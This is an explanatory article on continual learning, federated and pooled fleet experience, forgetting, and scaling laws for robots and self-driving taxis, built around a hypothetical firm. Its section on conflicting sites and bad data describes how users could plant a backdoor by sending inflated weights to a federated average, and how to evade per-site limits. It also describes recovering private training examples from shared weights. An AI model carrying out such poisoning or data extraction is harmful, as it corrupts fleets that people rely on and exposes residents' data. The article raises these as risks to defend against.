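Software companies can collect results more cheaply, because users judge the output as they work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has said that it trains its edit-suggestion model on whether programmers accept the suggestions. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, since a programmer may accept a line that fails a week later.

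### Merging and written notes

Engineers use merging for copies that have already trained separately for a long time. In the simplest version, they add every copy's weight changes to the shared starting weights. If a weight began at 1.0, rose to 1.2 in a robot that practised opening doors and fell to 0.9 in one that practised opening drawers, the changes are +0.2 and −0.1, and the merged weight is 1.1. Neither robot finished training with that value, so both skills may suffer.

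*ResMerge* (2026) suggests that it is better to merge some skills and keep others apart. The method adds small corrective networks to a trained robot model and uses a threshold to decide which of them to merge. A higher threshold means less merging. On a set of simulated tasks, an overall learning score rose from 71 to 79 per cent as the threshold went from 0.3 to 0.5, then fell to 47 per cent at 0.7.

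Copies can share what they learn through notes, which leaves their weights unchanged. A care robot writes that the resident in room 12 prefers to stand up from her left side, and any other copy can look this up before it enters the room. Staff can read, correct or delete the note, which is hard to do with a weight. Transformer explains that the chatbot Claude remembers its users in a similar way, by storing information from chats in a separate database.

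Patel uses the example of learning the saxophone to argue against relying on notes. He says even an endless line of students could never write a text that let a beginner play well at the first attempt. At some point the experience has to go into the brain, and he thinks the same is true of much of what AI must learn in a workplace.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replies in Transformer's article that developers only need to keep scaling up present systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. One fact supports his prediction. Patel's students have never played the saxophone, whereas a large model already has a great deal of skill when it reads the notes, so it is more like a professional who can use a colleague's notes on a difficult passage. Several models can take in one to two million tokens (word fragments) at once, enough for a shelf of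 novels, and can pick up a new task from examples in that text.

Notes should therefore work well when a lesson recombines skills the model already has, as in many office tasks. They are less promising for a robot that has to learn how much force a frail shoulder can bear, because much of that skill is hard to put into words. Patel's argument is stronger for Lowfield than for a company that sells software.

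### Why new lessons erase old ones

Every method that changes the weights risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys an earlier skill. Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its first task requires *a* + *b* = 2. Training has settled on *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. A second task requires *a* = 3. Training on the second task alone raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1, because *b* has no effect on that task. The sum is now 4, so the network fails its first task. Training on examples of both tasks together would find *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, which satisfies both.

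*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in agents that learned four parking manoeuvres in sequence. Agents trained with two of the three learning methods forgot earlier manoeuvres as they learned new ones. Agents trained with the third remembered them as long as their store of past experience held enough samples of the old tasks.

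Mixing old examples into new training, called replay, can greatly reduce forgetting. In one experiment in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a language model's accuracy on an old coding task fell from 100 to 5.43 per cent after ordinary training on a new one. With replay, it was 97.83 per cent, and the model also learned the new task slightly better. But on a separate, stricter test, accuracy with replay was lower, at 73.96 per cent.

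Uneven experience makes forgetting worse. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), small language models that learned from users' feedback after release forgot because the lessons covered their skills unevenly. The experience from Lowfield's fleet is also uneven, since its taxis supply ten hours for every hour from a care robot. A company that trained one model on the incoming data would have to hold back some of the driving data or repeat the care data to balance them.

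Replay requires old data, which many organisations cannot keep. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) found that replay almost eliminated forgetting, but proposes future work on methods without replay for platforms that may not retain past data.

Engineers at Bosch had this problem in a factory with models that predict when machines need maintenance, because the volume of data and company rules often prevent storage. Their method, ReCL, described in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026), recovers approximate training examples from the network's weights. Under certain conditions, a fully trained network's weights come close to a weighted sum of the changes that individual training examples would make to them. ReCL starts with random inputs and adjusts them until they would produce the network's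 actual weights. It then trains the network on these reconstructed examples alongside the new ones.

The Bosch researchers report large gains on standard image collections, a public industrial dataset and data from a high-volume precision-machining process. However, the theory applies only to a restricted class of networks. An earlier version of the paper, by Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), tested fairly simple networks and excluded common components such as bias terms. A robot model with billions of weights is far more complex.

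Large models may also forget less. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that broad early training helps robot models keep old skills, and that knowledge often survives inside the network after performance drops. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) offers the explanation that new training changes a model's outputs quickly but its internal representations slowly, so users can sometimes recover a lost ability with a different prompt. That would make a lost skill easier to retrain, but a resident's robot could still be unable to lift properly until the skill is restored.

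### Conflicting sites, private data and bad data

Some sites need opposite behaviour. If one care home's data push a weight towards +1 and another's push it equally hard towards −1, federated averaging returns 0, which may suit neither. A model can often avoid the conflict if its inputs show where it is. For example, a taxi can drive on the left in London and on the right in Los Angeles. The conflict remains when the inputs leave out the relevant fact, such as which arm a resident broke last year. A local adapter or a written note would then work better than changing every copy's weights.

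Forgetting is harder to prevent in a federation, because the server does not hold the old examples that replay would need. Wu and Huang (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Federated Continual Learning in Mobile Autonomous Systems*, studied fleets that keep adapting to new terrain. They conclude from a mathematical analysis that performance must degrade over a long enough period, so they add a recovery stage that repairs the model after it has forgotten. Their experiments show how much this helps with terrain recognition. Their mathematical result applies to this kind of fleet and may not hold for every system.

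Sharing weights doesn't guarantee privacy. ReCL rebuilds old training examples from a network's weights to prevent forgetting, and an outsider could do the same to spy. Janetzky and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered the whole training set of some simple classifiers from their weights alone. Less may be recoverable from larger networks, but a care home could not assume that nobody could recover its residents' images from the weights it returned.

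People may also ask a company to remove what it learned from them. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot that several users corrected in turn, then compared ways of making it forget one of them. When users had corrected the robot by taking over its controls, retraining on everyone else's sessions in the original order worked. When they had only nudged its movements, no method worked fully, because the other users had been reacting to habits that the removed person had taught. A fleet that pools what it learns from thousands of households would have this problem on a far larger scale, though the study tested only two simulated tasks with scripted users.

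Bad data can enter by accident. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes how a robot's control program could crash and restart while the data centre is still computing its next movement. If the restarted program accepted that movement, the recording would pair an action with the wrong camera image. No error message would appear, and the model would train on the mismatch. The researchers attached an identifier to every message so that the restarted program could reject old ones.

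Users could also introduce faults on purpose. Patel asks how a company that combines lessons across users would stop some of them from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal sets off. Plain averaging would not prevent this. If the care home with 100 examples returned a weight of 100 instead of 2.0, the combined weight would jump from 1.25 to 25.75. A server can limit how far any one site moves the average, but the same limit would reduce the influence of an honest site with unusual experience, such as the only depot where it snows. An attacker who controlled many sites could also shift the average while keeping each site within the limit.

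### The cost of updating too quickly

The obvious safeguard is to test each new version, but this takes time. If an update causes a dangerous fault once in 10,000 rides, Lowfield would need about 30,000 trial rides for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. With a hundred test taxis each giving 20 rides a day, that would take 15 days. To update every day, Lowfield would have to run much larger trials or let faults this rare reach the whole fleet undetected.

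An average score is also a poor guide to whether an update is safe. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tested updates to driving planners, which choose a self-driving car's path. In its main experiment, an update to one type of planner changed the outcome, from success to failure or the reverse, in 26 to 29 per cent of scenarios outside the group it had trained on. The overall success rate in those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points, because most of the changes cancelled out. A company that looked only at the overall rate would miss many of the scenarios that its cars used to handle and now fail. A regulator approving a system that keeps changing would have the same problem.

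Very frequent updates can reduce what the system learns. In the phone-packing experiment, the robots' success rate was 86.7 per cent when they received new weights every 500 training steps, 80 per cent when they received them every 1,500 steps, and only 75 per cent when they received them every 100. The researchers suggest that with very frequent updates, the robots collected too little experience with each version.

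*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a March 2026 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors at MIT, gives a more general result about people who learn partly from an AI. It starts from the DeGroot model, in which each person holds an estimate of some unknown quantity and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of their own and other people's estimates. Suppose two equally well-informed people begin with estimates of 8 and 12, so that the best combined estimate is 10. If the first gives three-quarters of the weight to her own estimate in each round and the second gives half to his, both end up at 9.33. The learning gap is the distance between people's long-run beliefs and the estimate that uses everyone's information efficiently, which here is 0.67.

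Acemoglu's model adds an AI aggregator that trains on the population's beliefs and feeds a combined signal back to the population. The next beliefs it trains on already reflect its last answer, so it can count the same information again. The main result is a threshold in the speed of updating. A range of ways to weight the training data improves learning across a broad class of environments, but only if updating is slower than this threshold. Faster updating is not necessarily harmful, but its designer cannot rely on any such weighting to help across the whole class.

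In the model, local aggregators, which train on nearby or specialised data, improve learning in every environment it covers. Replacing them with a single global aggregator worsens learning about at least one aspect of the world.

These results depend on assumptions that a fleet of robots may not meet. The model describes people who average opinions, and it leaves out neural networks, collisions and hardware damage. It applies most directly where copies influence the data they later learn from. For example, if cautious taxis encourage other drivers to cut in, the next version will train on recordings with more cutting in, a problem the fleet helped create. The company would then have reason to update more slowly and keep some models local, even though separate models cost more to run.

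### Continual learning in late 2026

At the end of 2025, some researchers, including Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, expected continual learning to be solved in a satisfying way during 2026, according to the publication Transformer. Google had just published Nested Learning, a design in which some weights change quickly to absorb new information while others change slowly to preserve what the model already knows. Its test model, HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but was tested only at sizes up to 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the design probably just made the model forget a little less.

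Companies were already under strong pressure to find a solution. A report on an October 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, called it unsustainable to retrain large models from scratch whenever new data arrive. Most companies instead continue training the existing model on a mixture of old and new data, which is cheaper and is how replay became common practice.

Progress on robots in 2026 was real but limited to known lists of tasks. *ACCRUE* (2026), from October, reports a reinforcement learning method for learning a series of tasks. The method's final success score was 0.961, against 0.611 for plain replay, and it forgot far less. *Dream to Remember* (2026), from the same month, still described reinforcement learning without catastrophic forgetting as a central challenge. According to that paper, even current general-purpose robot models have no built-in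 way to keep adapting while reliably preserving earlier abilities.

Liu sets a higher standard than either paper was meant to meet. He thinks a system that learns as a person does would have to gather its own training data from whatever happens to it, work out what problem it is facing, and learn new things without losing what it learned before. In the phone-packing experiment, people chose the tasks, judged every attempt and reset every table. A firm like Lowfield could run a fleet this way today, but it would need staff to tell the machines which of their 160,000 hours a day had gone well.

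## Whether pooled experience compounds

A company could retrain its fleet on each month's recordings and improve it every time without the improvements coming any faster. For the gains to compound, a better system has to bring in more work, and that work has to produce enough new experience to keep the cycle going.

Patel described the most ambitious version of this loop in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he called it a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". His argument runs as follows:

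1. Companies put copies of one AI to work in many different jobs.
2. Each copy learns on the job, as a person would.
3. Unlike people, the copies can merge what they learn.
4. One system therefore learns, in effect, how to do every job in the world.
5. Such a system might soon amount to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, even if researchers found no better algorithms.

Breadth alone does not establish the argument's conclusion. A system that merged the experience of every nurse and every electrician would have broader experience than anyone alive, yet it might wire a house no better than a good electrician. To do better, it would have to learn more from a million electricians' jobs than any one electrician could, or apply what it learned in one trade to another.

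The speed of Patel's explosion depends partly on how much computing learning takes. In his reply to the essay, Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. He expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If an AI could learn as much from each example as the best human learners, with the same amount of computing, existing hardware would make it vastly superhuman almost at once. He concluded that AI will either learn less from each example or need more computing to learn as much. If good learning turns out to need a great deal of computing, the explosion would be slower.

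By December 2025, Patel was arguing that no single company would get far ahead of the others. He expects one lab to release a partial version of continual learning, and its rivals to work out the method by using the product and then copy it. Human-level learning may take another five to ten years. He adds that earlier supposed feedback loops, such as the one from chatbot users' engagement, did little to reduce competition between AI companies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought progress could be more sudden. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz collected, he wrote that the obstacle might remain until somebody discovers a trick that removes it. A company that kept such a trick secret could gather experience for months before anyone else.

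### Why contact with the world takes time

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) agrees that AI will learn most jobs only by doing them, but he treats this as a reason to expect slower progress. He argues against the idea that automated researchers in a closed data centre could quickly build a system that is good at everything, and cites Patel in support.

Reed argues that the internet has descriptions of most tasks and advice about them, but no record of anyone doing them. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work itself. Training an AI for other tasks on descriptions and advice is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Learning far more from each example would not help an AI with tasks for which it has no examples.

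Reed also doubts that simulation could fill the gap, because nobody inside the data centre could tell whether a practised skill worked outside it. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of programming. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, so an isolated AI would improve at its tests without improving at the job. Some information also doesn't exist until the AI acts, since customers reveal what they want only when somebody offers them a choice.

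Reed admits that part of this is a guess. Much of his support comes from analogies, including his own defeats at a twelve-hour board game after weeks of preparation. Still, if he is right, deployment is as valuable as Patel thinks, and more copies cannot remove all the delay. For example, Lowfield might want to know which way of helping people out of bed leads to the fewest falls over three months. It could compare many more methods at once with 100,000 care robots than with 1,000, but it would still wait three months for the answer. If each round of trials built on the last, it could run at most four rounds a year. A taxi that brakes for a cyclist gets its result within seconds, so extra taxis would speed up that kind of learning much more.

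### The arithmetic of the loop

In many studies of neural networks, error falls as a power of the amount of training data:

error = a × D^(−b)

D is the total pooled experience, such as hours of driving. The constant a sets the scale of the error, and the exponent b sets how quickly error falls as experience grows. Ten times as much experience multiplies the error by 10^(−b), which cuts it by about 21 per cent at b = 0.1 and about 50 per cent at b = 0.3. At b = 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times the experience.

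Let quality mean the amount of work a machine does per error, such as hours driven per mistake. If error falls as D^(−b), quality rises as D^b. Now let the fleet grow as quality^h, where h measures how strongly a better system attracts more work. If quality doubles, the fleet doubles at h = 1 and quadruples at h = 2. The size of the fleet determines how much new experience arrives, so

dD/dt = k × D^(bh)

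Here dD/dt is the experience added per year, and k is a constant that depends on the size of the starting fleet and its working hours. Dividing both sides by D gives the proportional growth rate, k × D^(bh − 1). If bh is below 1, D keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. If bh equals 1, the percentage stays the same and growth is exponential. If bh is above 1, the percentage rises and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, though a real fleet would run out of factories, customers or permits before then.

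The table below uses b = 0.3 and a fleet that begins with one year's worth of experience at its starting size.

| h | bh | Experience after ten years | Errors left after ten years | Time each doubling of experience takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed fleet) | 0 | 11 times the start | 49% | Twice as long as the one before |
| 1 | 0.3 | 19.5 times | 41% | 1.6 times as long |
| 2 | 0.6 | 56 times | 30% | 1.3 times as long |
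| 3.33 | 1 | 22,000 times | 5% | The same |
| 5 | 1.5 | Infinite after two years | None | 0.7 times as long |

At h = 1, the loop nearly doubles the experience the company has after ten years, but it reduces the remaining errors only from 49 to 41 per cent of their starting level. Customers would see a growing fleet and a steadily improving system, although a fleet of fixed size would have produced most of the improvement. Exponential growth requires h to equal 1/b, which is 3.3 at b = 0.3 and 10 at b = 0.1, because doubling experience must double the fleet.

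The formula makes several assumptions that favour the loop. It assumes that errors can keep falling towards zero, although in many tasks more data cannot reduce them below a certain level. It also assumes that the fleet grows as soon as quality improves, and that old recordings stay useful as roads, products and homes change. On the other hand, h need not be constant. If a regulator bans driverless taxis until they are safer than human drivers, a small improvement can take the fleet from nothing to thousands of cars.

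### Evidence from driving

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models on data from 447,000 hours of Waymo driving. The models predicted where the car and other road users would go over the next 11 seconds. Prediction error fell with training compute, following a power law plus a constant. Models from larger training runs also had fewer failures in simulation, where a failure meant causing a collision or travelling much more or much less distance than the human driver had.

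These results describe the effect of increasing computing, with data and model size growing alongside it, so they do not give a value of b. They do suggest that learning from more experience takes much more computing. The most efficient amount of data grew as computing to the power 0.44. At that rate, a company with ten times the data would want nearly 200 times the computing and a model about 27 times as large, so its fleet could gather more experience than its training budget would let it use.

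Human safety drivers drove all of those hours, so the study cannot show what a fleet learns from its own mistakes. It does show that a car can learn from the traffic around it, since ten miles of watching other road users taught the models about as much as two or three miles of the car's own driving. However, Waymo's cars recorded both kinds of data, so recordings from another company's vehicles might be less useful.

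Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of data more directly in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a simple network at the chip maker NVIDIA to turn camera images into a planned path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Its error fell towards a floor as the data increased, and b was about 0.4 for the part of the error above that floor. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error in the car's predicted position three seconds ahead from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres, or by 2.6 per cent.

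A further improvement of 1 per cent would take an estimated 4,000 more hours of driving, 3 per cent about 29,000 and 5 per cent about 273,000. Lowfield's taxis log 100,000 hours a day, so they would reach the 5 per cent gain's requirement in under three days. Little further gain would remain, because the fitted curve implies that more driving could cut this network's error by at most about 7 per cent. A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with only about 3,000 hours, so some of the limit lies in the network, and Lowfield might eventually gain more from a better model than from more taxis.

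*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller exponent, b = 0.188, which means that ten times the data cuts error by 35 per cent. The researchers worked with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and trained on up to 4 million recordings.

Both exponents describe how closely a planned path matches a human driver's. More data helped less regularly when the networks had to drive in simulation. NVIDIA's network travelled further before leaving the road as its data increased to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre. Zheng and colleagues found no power law in simulated driving, where safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model that imitated recorded driving approached a plateau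 after about 20,000 scenes. Waymo's simulated failures kept falling, perhaps because its researchers enlarged the models along with the data and gave them ready-made descriptions of the surrounding traffic.

Naumann and colleagues partly blame the plateau on training the network to imitate human drivers. Human drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the road, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover when the network drifts. A working fleet would record many of its own drifts and the corrections. The value of b could therefore be higher for a fleet's own experience than for human driving, but none of these studies measured it for a fleet.

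### Evidence from robots and retail

Robot arms appear to need varied demonstrations more than repeated ones. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) drew on more than 40,000 demonstrations recorded with hand-held grippers and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The main tasks were pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. The gap between the robots' score and a perfect one shrank roughly as a power of the number of different places and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 places and 64 objects, performance levelled off at about 800 of the more than 6,400 demonstrations recorded.

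Robots trained in 32 places, with a different object in each, succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in places they had never seen. For the mouse task, the researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 out of 1 would take 1,191 combinations of place and object. The robots scored about 0.93 with 32 combinations, so the prediction implies an exponent of roughly 0.5. That is higher than in the driving studies, but it applies to one simple task at a time, and the researchers did not test the prediction.

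These results affect what should count toward D for Lowfield. Its taxis meet different traffic every day, but a care robot may spend a year in the same building. Once the robot knows the rooms and the residents, further hours there add little that other robots can use. The fleet's useful experience in care would then grow mainly when the company placed robots in new homes, and the 10,000 care hours the fleet logs each day would overstate D.

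People provided the demonstrations in that study. Wang and colleagues' 16 robots did improve through four hours of their own work, but two scores, one before and one after, cannot show how soon the gains would have slowed.

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, with diminishing returns. Adding more products to a category brought almost no improvement. According to the version they published in 2019, theory had suggested gains from both, with errors shrinking as 1/√T for T time periods and as 1/√N for N products. Each of those terms corresponds to b = 0.5.

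The flat result for products is evidence against assuming that pooling experience of different things automatically helps. But it concerns one retailer's forecasting methods, and newer neural networks may find patterns across products that those methods missed. Amazon's forecasts also improved over the years for reasons other than the amount of data, and the researchers attribute this improvement to new models and better technology. They did not measure whether better forecasts brought in more customers, so their results provide no estimate of h.

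### Ordinary hours and rare events

Patel asks whether the millionth AI consultant would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. In driving, the answer is probably yes. If a hazard occurs once in 10 million hours of driving, a person who drives for an hour a day would meet it about once in 27,000 years. Lowfield's taxis would meet it every 100 days, and a fleet ten times as large would meet it every ten days.

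A simple model shows how rare events can produce a power law. In it, 10 kinds of event each happen once in 1,000 hours, 50 kinds each happen once in 10,000 hours, 250 kinds each happen once in 100,000 hours, and so on. Each group has five times as many kinds of event as the last, but each kind is ten times rarer, so the group as a whole causes half as many errors. If the fleet masters an event after meeting it a few times, ten times the experience lets it master one more group. That halves the remaining errors, which corresponds to b = 0.3. If each group had eight times as many kinds as the last, ten times the experience would remove only 20 per cent of the remaining errors, and b would be about 0.1.

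In this model a large fleet never runs out of things to learn, but it learns nothing new from almost all of its driving. Ordinary lane-keeping made up 92 per cent of NVIDIA's recordings. Average error can also hide the most important failures, since a car that follows straight roads a centimetre more accurately may still fail to stop for a child.

Choosing the right recordings can make up for a smaller fleet. Zheng and colleagues doubled the number of recordings of two types of situation that their network handled badly, while keeping the total the same. Errors in those situations fell by 9.7 to 16.9 per cent, and by 22.8 to 32.9 per cent when they quadrupled the number. The change involved only hundreds or thousands of recordings in a set of 2 million. At b = 0.188, doubling the whole set would cut average error by about 12 per cent, so a few thousand well-chosen recordings reduced errors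 in the hard cases about as much as 2 million more would reduce errors in driving overall.

A small company that searched its recordings carefully, or staged known hazards on a test track, could keep up with a larger, more careless rival for some time. But it could not stage a hazard nobody had thought of, and the larger fleet would usually meet such a hazard first.

### How much work a better system wins

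Nobody seems to have published a measurement of h for taxis or robots. Waymo's record is only weak evidence, because the company gained rides almost entirely by adding cars. Better software may have helped it win permission and investment for those cars, but the published figures are not enough to separate that effect from the effects of the money and permits themselves.

Software customers' behaviour suggests that h could be high or low. Many of Vercel's customers switch models so quickly that a small lead in quality can attract a lot of work, but the popularity of cheaper models on OpenRouter implies that many customers stop paying for higher quality once a system is good enough. A company that grows by taking its rivals' customers will also run out of customers to take.

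If we use the exponents from the driving studies and ignore the floor that NVIDIA found, exponential growth would require h to be between about 2.5 and 5.3. Doubling quality would then have to make the fleet nearly six times as large at the low end of that range, and about 40 times as large at the high end. Either is possible while a service is small and new, but implausible for a taxi company that already serves most people who want a taxi.

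Pooled experience alone therefore seems unlikely to cause lasting exponential growth within one trade. Patel's argument is stronger if a single system keeps entering new trades, because each would begin with the large gains of the first few thousand hours. The argument would then depend on how much skill carried over from earlier trades and how many trades were left to enter.

### A test for compounding

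A company with enough outside money could grow exponentially even if its machines learned nothing, so fast growth would not prove that a fleet's experience was compounding. Waymo's rides kept doubling for almost two years, but investors were paying for new cars throughout.

Lowfield could find b by training copies of the same model on a tenth, a half and all of its fleet's recordings. It would then count each version's errors in supervised service, counting rare events separately. To find h, it could release the better version in some cities, chosen at random, and keep the older one in the others, with the same prices and advertising everywhere. After a year, it would compare how many machines customers kept busy in each group of cities.

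If doubling the recordings cut errors by 19 per cent, b would be 0.3. If the cities with the better version then kept 10 per cent more machines busy, bh would be about 0.14, and the loop would add little to what a fixed fleet could learn. For bh to reach 1, those cities would have to keep twice as many machines busy. Lowfield would need to repeat the test as it grew, because a result from 16,000 machines might not hold for a million.

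## What carries over between cars, robots and care work

Lowfield's taxis log ten hours of work for every hour its care robots log. If driving taught the system even a little about care, Lowfield would start with an advantage over a firm that makes only care robots. Otherwise, the company would be running three separate businesses from one data centre. How much carries over differs for each kind of knowledge the work requires.

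| Kind of knowledge | In a taxi | In a care robot | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Seeing a pedestrian behind a parked van | Seeing a foot caught in a blanket | Fairly far, because light, depth and objects follow the same rules in both places |
| Predicting how people move | Whether someone will step off the kerb | Whether a seated resident is about to stand | Partly, because distances and warning signs differ |
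| Language | "Drop me at the side entrance" | "Not that arm, it hurts" | Furthest of all |
| Control of a body | Steering and braking | Moving two arms and their grippers | Hardly at all from car to arm, and better between similar arms |
| Knowledge of a person or place | Where a hospital lets taxis stop | How the resident in room 12 likes to stand up | Not at all, though the habit of checking the notes does |

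*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) explains why control carries over so poorly. A plan such as "lift the cup" suits any robot with an arm, but a gripper with a different number of fingers needs a different grasp. The same command to move the hand slightly forward can also make one robot press harder than another, because their arms and controllers respond differently. The extra force may not matter when the robot is picking up a towel, but it could hurt somebody with a stiff shoulder.

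The survey sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the main work left to do before a new robot could use them. Stopping safely and recovering after a failure was not the main remaining work for any of them. Domae and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet made recovery a central goal, so a company entering care could not expect to find a ready-made way to do it in published work. The sorting was a matter of judgement, since the three researchers who did it all agreed on the remaining work in only 10 of the 21 cases.

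It is an open question whether skill at predicting people's movements carries over between driving and care work. Posture and gaze matter in both, but a driving model forecasts the paths of people who are mostly upright and several metres away. A care robot has to detect from close by that a seated woman has shifted her weight forward and may fall when she stands.

### Skills that move between robot bodies

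The best evidence of transfer comes from robot arms. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) gathered more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained models on data from nine kinds of arm. They then tested Google's robot on tasks recorded only on a different arm, the WidowX. A model trained only on the Google robot's recordings scored 27.3 per cent, while one trained on the pooled recordings scored 75.8 per cent. When the researchers removed the main WidowX dataset from the pool, the score fell to 42.8 per cent, so much of the gain came from recordings of the arm that had already done the tasks.

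Pooling data could also make a model worse. On tasks the Google robot already knew, the success rate of a small model with 35 million weights fell from 92 to 73 per cent when it was trained on the pooled data, while a model with 55 billion weights achieved 91 per cent. A company whose model must be small enough to run on a machine's own computer could therefore lose some of the benefit of pooling. The researchers did not test robots that were missing from the training data, or robots with very different sensors and motors.

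By March 2025, Google DeepMind could adapt a model to a new two-armed robot with a small amount of extra data. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 63 per cent after that extra training. The successor model, described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), ran two different two-armed robots and a humanoid called Apollo with one set of weights, without retraining for each body. DeepMind tested each robot on tasks it had recorded only on another, and models trained on a single body did poorly.

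One of the two-armed robots already had a large dataset and gained little from the other two robots' recordings until the researchers added a training method that aligns the movements of different bodies. Apollo had the least data of its own and gained the most from the pooled recordings, but the alignment method helped it less, perhaps because its body differs so much from the others. Lowfield's care robots would be in Apollo's position. They have the most to gain from sharing, but they differ far more from a taxi than from any robot arm.

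*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Physical Intelligence model that folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms in 80 per cent of attempts, although the company had never recorded laundry folding on those arms. Most of its folding recordings came from light two-armed robots, whose arms are shorter and much lighter than the UR5e's. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, whereas people operating the lighter robots often tilted the gripper, so it was doing more than replaying recordings. Ten expert human operators succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time, but they were folding shirts with the UR5e pair for the first time, so the result does not show that the model matches somebody who has practised.

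When the same team removed the most varied fifth of its robot data and trained again, performance on new tasks fell much further than when it removed a random fifth. This result favours a company that works in several trades, since each would add variety, but the data all came from robots with arms.

Results on unfamiliar robot bodies vary widely. *SkelWAM* (2026), which uses a robot's skeleton as a guide, averaged 43.3 per cent across ten new bodies, against 7.1 per cent for the best earlier method tested. It scored about 61 per cent on tasks that varied the layout or the objects, but only 15 per cent when the goal varied and 18 per cent on long tasks. In *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra learned skills with four robot bodies, then used those skills unchanged on new bodies with a success rate of 74.0 per cent, compared with 88.5 per cent on the original four.

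Success rates like these give a company a head start in a new trade but are too low for a product. According to *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, most real work requires success rates of 97 to 99.9 per cent or higher. Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and cars, needed about four months to raise a robot's success rate at inserting one kind of nut from 90.2 to 98 per cent.

A rough formula shows how much a head start could be worth to Lowfield's care robots:

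useful hours = care hours + w × warehouse hours + x × taxi hours

Here w and x are the fractions of an hour of care experience that an hour in each of the other two trades is worth. Suppose w is 0.1 and x is 0.01, both invented values. Each day's experience from all three trades would then be worth 16,000 hours of care experience, compared with 10,000 from care work alone. If error falls with experience at b = 0.3, the care robots would make 13 per cent fewer errors than they would with care experience alone. If every hour in the other trades were worth a full hour of care experience, they would make 56 per cent fewer. Lowfield could estimate x by training a care model with and without the taxi data, much as O'Neill and colleagues did when they removed the WidowX recordings.

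### Car makers' claims to have one model

Elon Musk linked Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, to its cars when he announced it in August 2021. He described the cars as robots on wheels and argued that it made sense to put the same technology into a human form. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said that a neural network built to simulate driving also worked for Optimus, and showed generated video of the robot moving through a factory. This is some evidence that Tesla can reuse its tools, and perhaps its methods for seeing and navigating. To test whether driving data helps Optimus, Tesla would have to compare the robot's work with and without that data, and it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

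The Chinese car maker XPeng makes a similar claim. Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day new AI model powering robots robotaxis and flying cars* (2025) describes planned robotaxis that steer by camera using the company's new vision-language-action model. TechNode's *Xpeng targets 2026 with three robotaxi models and mass produced humanoid robot* (2025) reports that XPeng's humanoid robot, IRON, combines the same type of model with two others, labelled VLM and VLT. Both machines run on XPeng's own Turing chips, four in a robotaxi and three in the robot. Shared chips and methods would save XPeng money even if the robot learned nothing from the cars.

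According to *Xpeng AI Day XXXX*, a forum post that seems to repeat Electrek's coverage, XPeng spent a year trying to use its IRON robot to tighten screws on an assembly line in its own factory, which it considered the easiest human job to replace. It concluded that the robot did worse than employees and cost too much to repair. The trial may have used older software, but better software would not have made the robot's hands sturdier. BriefGlance's *XPeng Advances Physical AI with VLA2.0 Mass Production and World Model Blueprint*, a brief and weak source, says the robot will start work in XPeng's shops early in 2027.

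Xiaomi's *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) presents a single model that set records on 17 robot benchmarks and did well on 12 driving benchmarks. The paper reports that training on both fields improved results in both. The robot benchmarks cover planning a task, judging where an object can be grasped and understanding space. The driving benchmarks cover seeing the surroundings, predicting what will happen and planning a route. This directly supports the idea that cars and robots can share perception and prediction. But a model that can judge where to hold a cup may still be unable to pick it up.

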